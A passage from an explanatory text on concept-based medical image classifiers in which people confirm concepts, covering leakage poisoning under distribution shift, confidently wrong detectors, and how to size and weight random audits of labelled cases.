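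More coverage also helps group 2 only if the labels are right. If the front-end model gives a concept the wrong weight for that group, correct answers about the concept can lead to confident mistakes on patients who might have been better off with a full review. Developers should therefore replay the policy with and without confirmation and report accuracy and coverage for each group.

### When the inputs change

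Replay tests the system only on cases like those in the validation data, but a clinic may later buy a new camera or see different patients.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied how well corrections work when images differ from the training data. With a standard concept bottleneck model, accuracy on ordinary and altered images converged as people corrected more concepts. Once a person has confirmed or corrected every concept, the front-end model receives the same inputs whether or not the image was altered.

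Concept embedding models did not recover in this way. Even after a person had corrected every concept, accuracy was still significantly lower on bird photographs with added noise than on ordinary ones. These models pass additional image information to the label predictor alongside the concepts, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove it. This information can be misleading on unfamiliar images, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. Their design, MixCEM, reduces the additional information when the concept predictions are uncertain.

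In the same experiments, concept predictions were much more uncertain on noisy photographs. This is encouraging because a selective predictor should abstain and ask questions more often when uncertainty is higher. But the study measured accuracy over all cases, not selective accuracy. Convergence may also require more answers than a limited budget allows.

Some changes can also make a detector confidently wrong. Suppose a reflection from a new camera looks like concept 3, and the detector gives that concept a probability of 0.97 in a lesion that lacks it. If concepts 1 and 2 also have probabilities of 0.97, the front-end model from case A gives a label probability of 0.970. The model then labels the lesion without asking a person to check any concept. If a person had checked concept 3, the label probability would have fallen to 0.710 and the model would have abstained. A similar failure can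 occur when the front-end model extrapolates to unfamiliar combinations of concepts, as with the robots whose feet were not on the concept list.

Correct concept values do not protect accuracy if the relationship between the concepts and the label changes. For example, a feature that indicates melanoma in one population may be common on harmless lesions in another. Confirming that feature would then make the model more confident in the wrong label.

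People's answers provide a partial warning that the accuracy target may no longer hold. When a calibrated detector returns probabilities near 0.6, people should find the concept about 60% of the time. If they start finding it only 40% of the time, either the detector no longer works as before or people have changed how they judge the concept. This comparison needs no extra work, but it covers only the concepts people check.

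### Random audits of labelled cases

To find confident mistakes, the clinic has to review some cases that the model has already labelled. It should choose them at random, because reviewing only the least confident labels would miss the mistakes described above. The reviewer should make a full diagnosis before seeing the model's label.

Even a fairly large audit can miss a rare problem. If the clinic reviews 85 of 850 labels each month and a fault causes mistakes on 1% of labels, the chance of finding at least one of those mistakes in a month is about 57%. A 95% chance takes about 299 reviews, or three and a half months.

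The clinic can review a larger share of the labels that followed confirmation, since there are fewer of them. It then has to weight the results to estimate overall accuracy:

| Labels | Number given | Reviewed | Mistakes found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without confirmation | 600 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| After confirmation | 250 | 50 | 7 | 14% |

Pooling the reviews gives an error rate of 10/110, or 9.1%. Weighting by the number of labels gives (600 × 5% + 250 × 14%) / 850, or 7.6%. The system as a whole appears to meet a 90% accuracy target, but the labels after confirmation, with a 14% error rate, appear to miss it.

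Checking the concepts during an audit helps locate the fault. If a concept is wrong, the error came from the detector or the person who confirmed it. If every concept is right but the label is wrong, the fault is probably in the front-end model or the concept list, although a label based on a probability will sometimes be wrong even when the model works properly.

Audits reduce the amount of work saved. On the sharp Sudoku boards, reviewing 5% of the labels given with up to three checks would lower WorkSaved by 4.2 points, twice the 2.1 points that confirmation added. Most of this reduction would occur even without confirmation, because the labels that the model gives unaided also need audits.

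In medicine, the reviewer's diagnosis may be wrong. A biopsy is more reliable, but a clinic cannot justify taking one from every lesion in a random audit, so it may have to follow some patients over time instead. If the audit shows a problem only in cases where a person confirmed concepts, the clinic can send such cases to full review while the developers refit the threshold. It can keep using the model's labels for cases that needed no confirmation.
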